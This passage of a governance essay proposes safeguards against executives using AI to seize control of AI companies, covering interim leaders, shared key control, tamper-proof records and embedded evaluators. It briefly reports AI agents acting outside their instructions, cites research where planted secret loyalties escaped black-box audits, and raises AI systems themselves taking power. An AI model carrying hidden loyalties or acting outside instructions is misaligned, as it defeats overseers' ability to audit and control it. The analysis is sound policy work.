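This objection is weaker when a company uses its own models, since it can adopt them without waiting for customers or regulators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This does not mean that Anthropic could manage without its staff, but a company's dependence on its staff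 could fall well before an army's does.

Kapoor and colleagues also think institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. Someone who accepts their view of the pace of change can therefore still support safeguards against seizures of power, and can expect more time to build them.

Plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article on a Ukrainian technology site, that new cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August. An insider who had replaced his human accomplices with AI would have few people left to help him if the systems stopped obeying. This risk should deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead, and the AI systems themselves could end up with the power.

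### Settling who is in charge

OpenAI had no interim leader whom both the board and the staff accepted. A company could avoid this by naming one in advance and limiting that person's powers. For example, an interim chief executive might be allowed to keep the business running but not to dismiss the security team or change who can use the most powerful models. The AI systems could also refuse to help with either until the board confirmed a permanent leader.

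These limits also protect the people the old leader appointed. If he expects to be dismissed, he can fill the security team with allies whom the interim leader will be unable to remove. The limits should therefore apply to him too, from when the board begins formal proceedings against him. Naming the interim leader in advance brings back the crown-prince problem, though less severely if that person cannot become the permanent chief executive.

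### Sharing control of critical access

A company could require several people to approve any major change to its most powerful systems. Suppose three of five key-holders must agree, and each independently has a 10% chance of joining an illegal scheme. The chance that at least three will join is below 1%. But if the chief executive chooses loyalists who each have a 60% chance of joining, the chance rises to 68%, compared with 60% if one loyalist held the only key.

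Shared control is therefore useful only if different people choose the key-holders. At Anthropic, for example, the trust, the founders and the employees could each choose some of them. Shared control also has to cover the person at the top. American nuclear crews work in pairs so that no crew member can launch a weapon alone, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

Shared control can also help a dismissed leader. If three of the five key-holders stay loyal to him, they can lock out his lawful successor. To prevent this, a court or an independent board committee would need the power to replace key-holders who refused to recognise the new leader, but that power could also be misused.

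### Records and protected reporting

Records of who used the most powerful systems, and what they changed, would help a new leader or an investigator discover abuse. The company would need to keep copies where the chief executive could not delete them. Training records are especially valuable. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that checks of training data reliably detected hidden loyalties that researchers had planted, while outside tests of the finished models usually missed them.

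Governments already have some rules of this kind. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes an American president's official records public property and transfers them to the National Archives at the end of the term. But the Act relies on the president to preserve them while in office. Detailed records also create a risk, because a leader who can read them may discover which employees have been investigating him.

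Those employees need a safe way to report what they find. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, protects some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks and requires the largest companies to provide an anonymous internal channel. It defines such risks mainly by deaths, injuries and financial damage, so it might not protect an employee who reported that a chief executive had secretly taken personal control of the company's models. Reporting channels also need checks, because plotters could otherwise use false reports to discredit a new leader.

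### Assessors who stay when the leader goes

Outside assessors could warn the board or the public about an abuse, but only if the leader cannot remove them first. Several AI companies have begun to let assessors work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like" access. According to Сизов, the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff.

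OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduced four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the terms of one of these projects.

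| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers with broad access | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

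These projects mainly study whether AI models misbehave, not whether executives misuse them. There is some overlap, because Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developer's intentions, as a model secretly loyal to one executive would. But those tests would not detect an executive who openly gave himself exclusive access to a well-behaved model.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, so a new chief executive cannot remove them. METR works at Anthropic by agreement, and such agreements can change quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that still allowed Anthropic to veto publication, though it did not. For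 the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, so readers at least know how much is missing.

Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI could cause particular trouble in a leadership dispute. According to Apollo's statement in Mowshowitz's article, it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The executive who decides whether to confirm a claim might be the person the claim is about. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

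Transluce can take its concerns directly to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its complete findings. This is valuable because it lets Transluce bypass the chief executive. But the foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, so in a crisis like the one in 2023 the committee would be on one side of the dispute. An assessor who reported only to the committee could help the directors remove a dangerous leader or build a weak case against an innocent one.

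Assessors who stay in place must also be able to reach firm conclusions. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. Assessors could much more easily check who has access to a model, and whether that has changed since the leader was dismissed, than whether the model might try to undermine human control.

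The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, could make outside assessment more regular. Signatories, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its own pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord.

Each company could make these pledges more useful during a change of leader by adopting a rule that it must give several months' notice before dismissing an auditor and explain its reasons to the board. Auditors could then observe the old leader's last months and the new leader's first. Without such a rule, either leader might be able to replace them at the most dangerous moment. A notice period could also let an outgoing leader leave friendly auditors behind, so an independent committee should choose them and their terms should be staggered.

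A legally required notice period does not always prevent sudden dismissals. American law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and abuse inside a government department. In January 2025, during the first week of his second term, Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them without notice. A federal judge ruled eight months later that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials who had sued. To protect assessors during a change of leader, a law would have to let them keep their access until a court had ruled on their dismissal.
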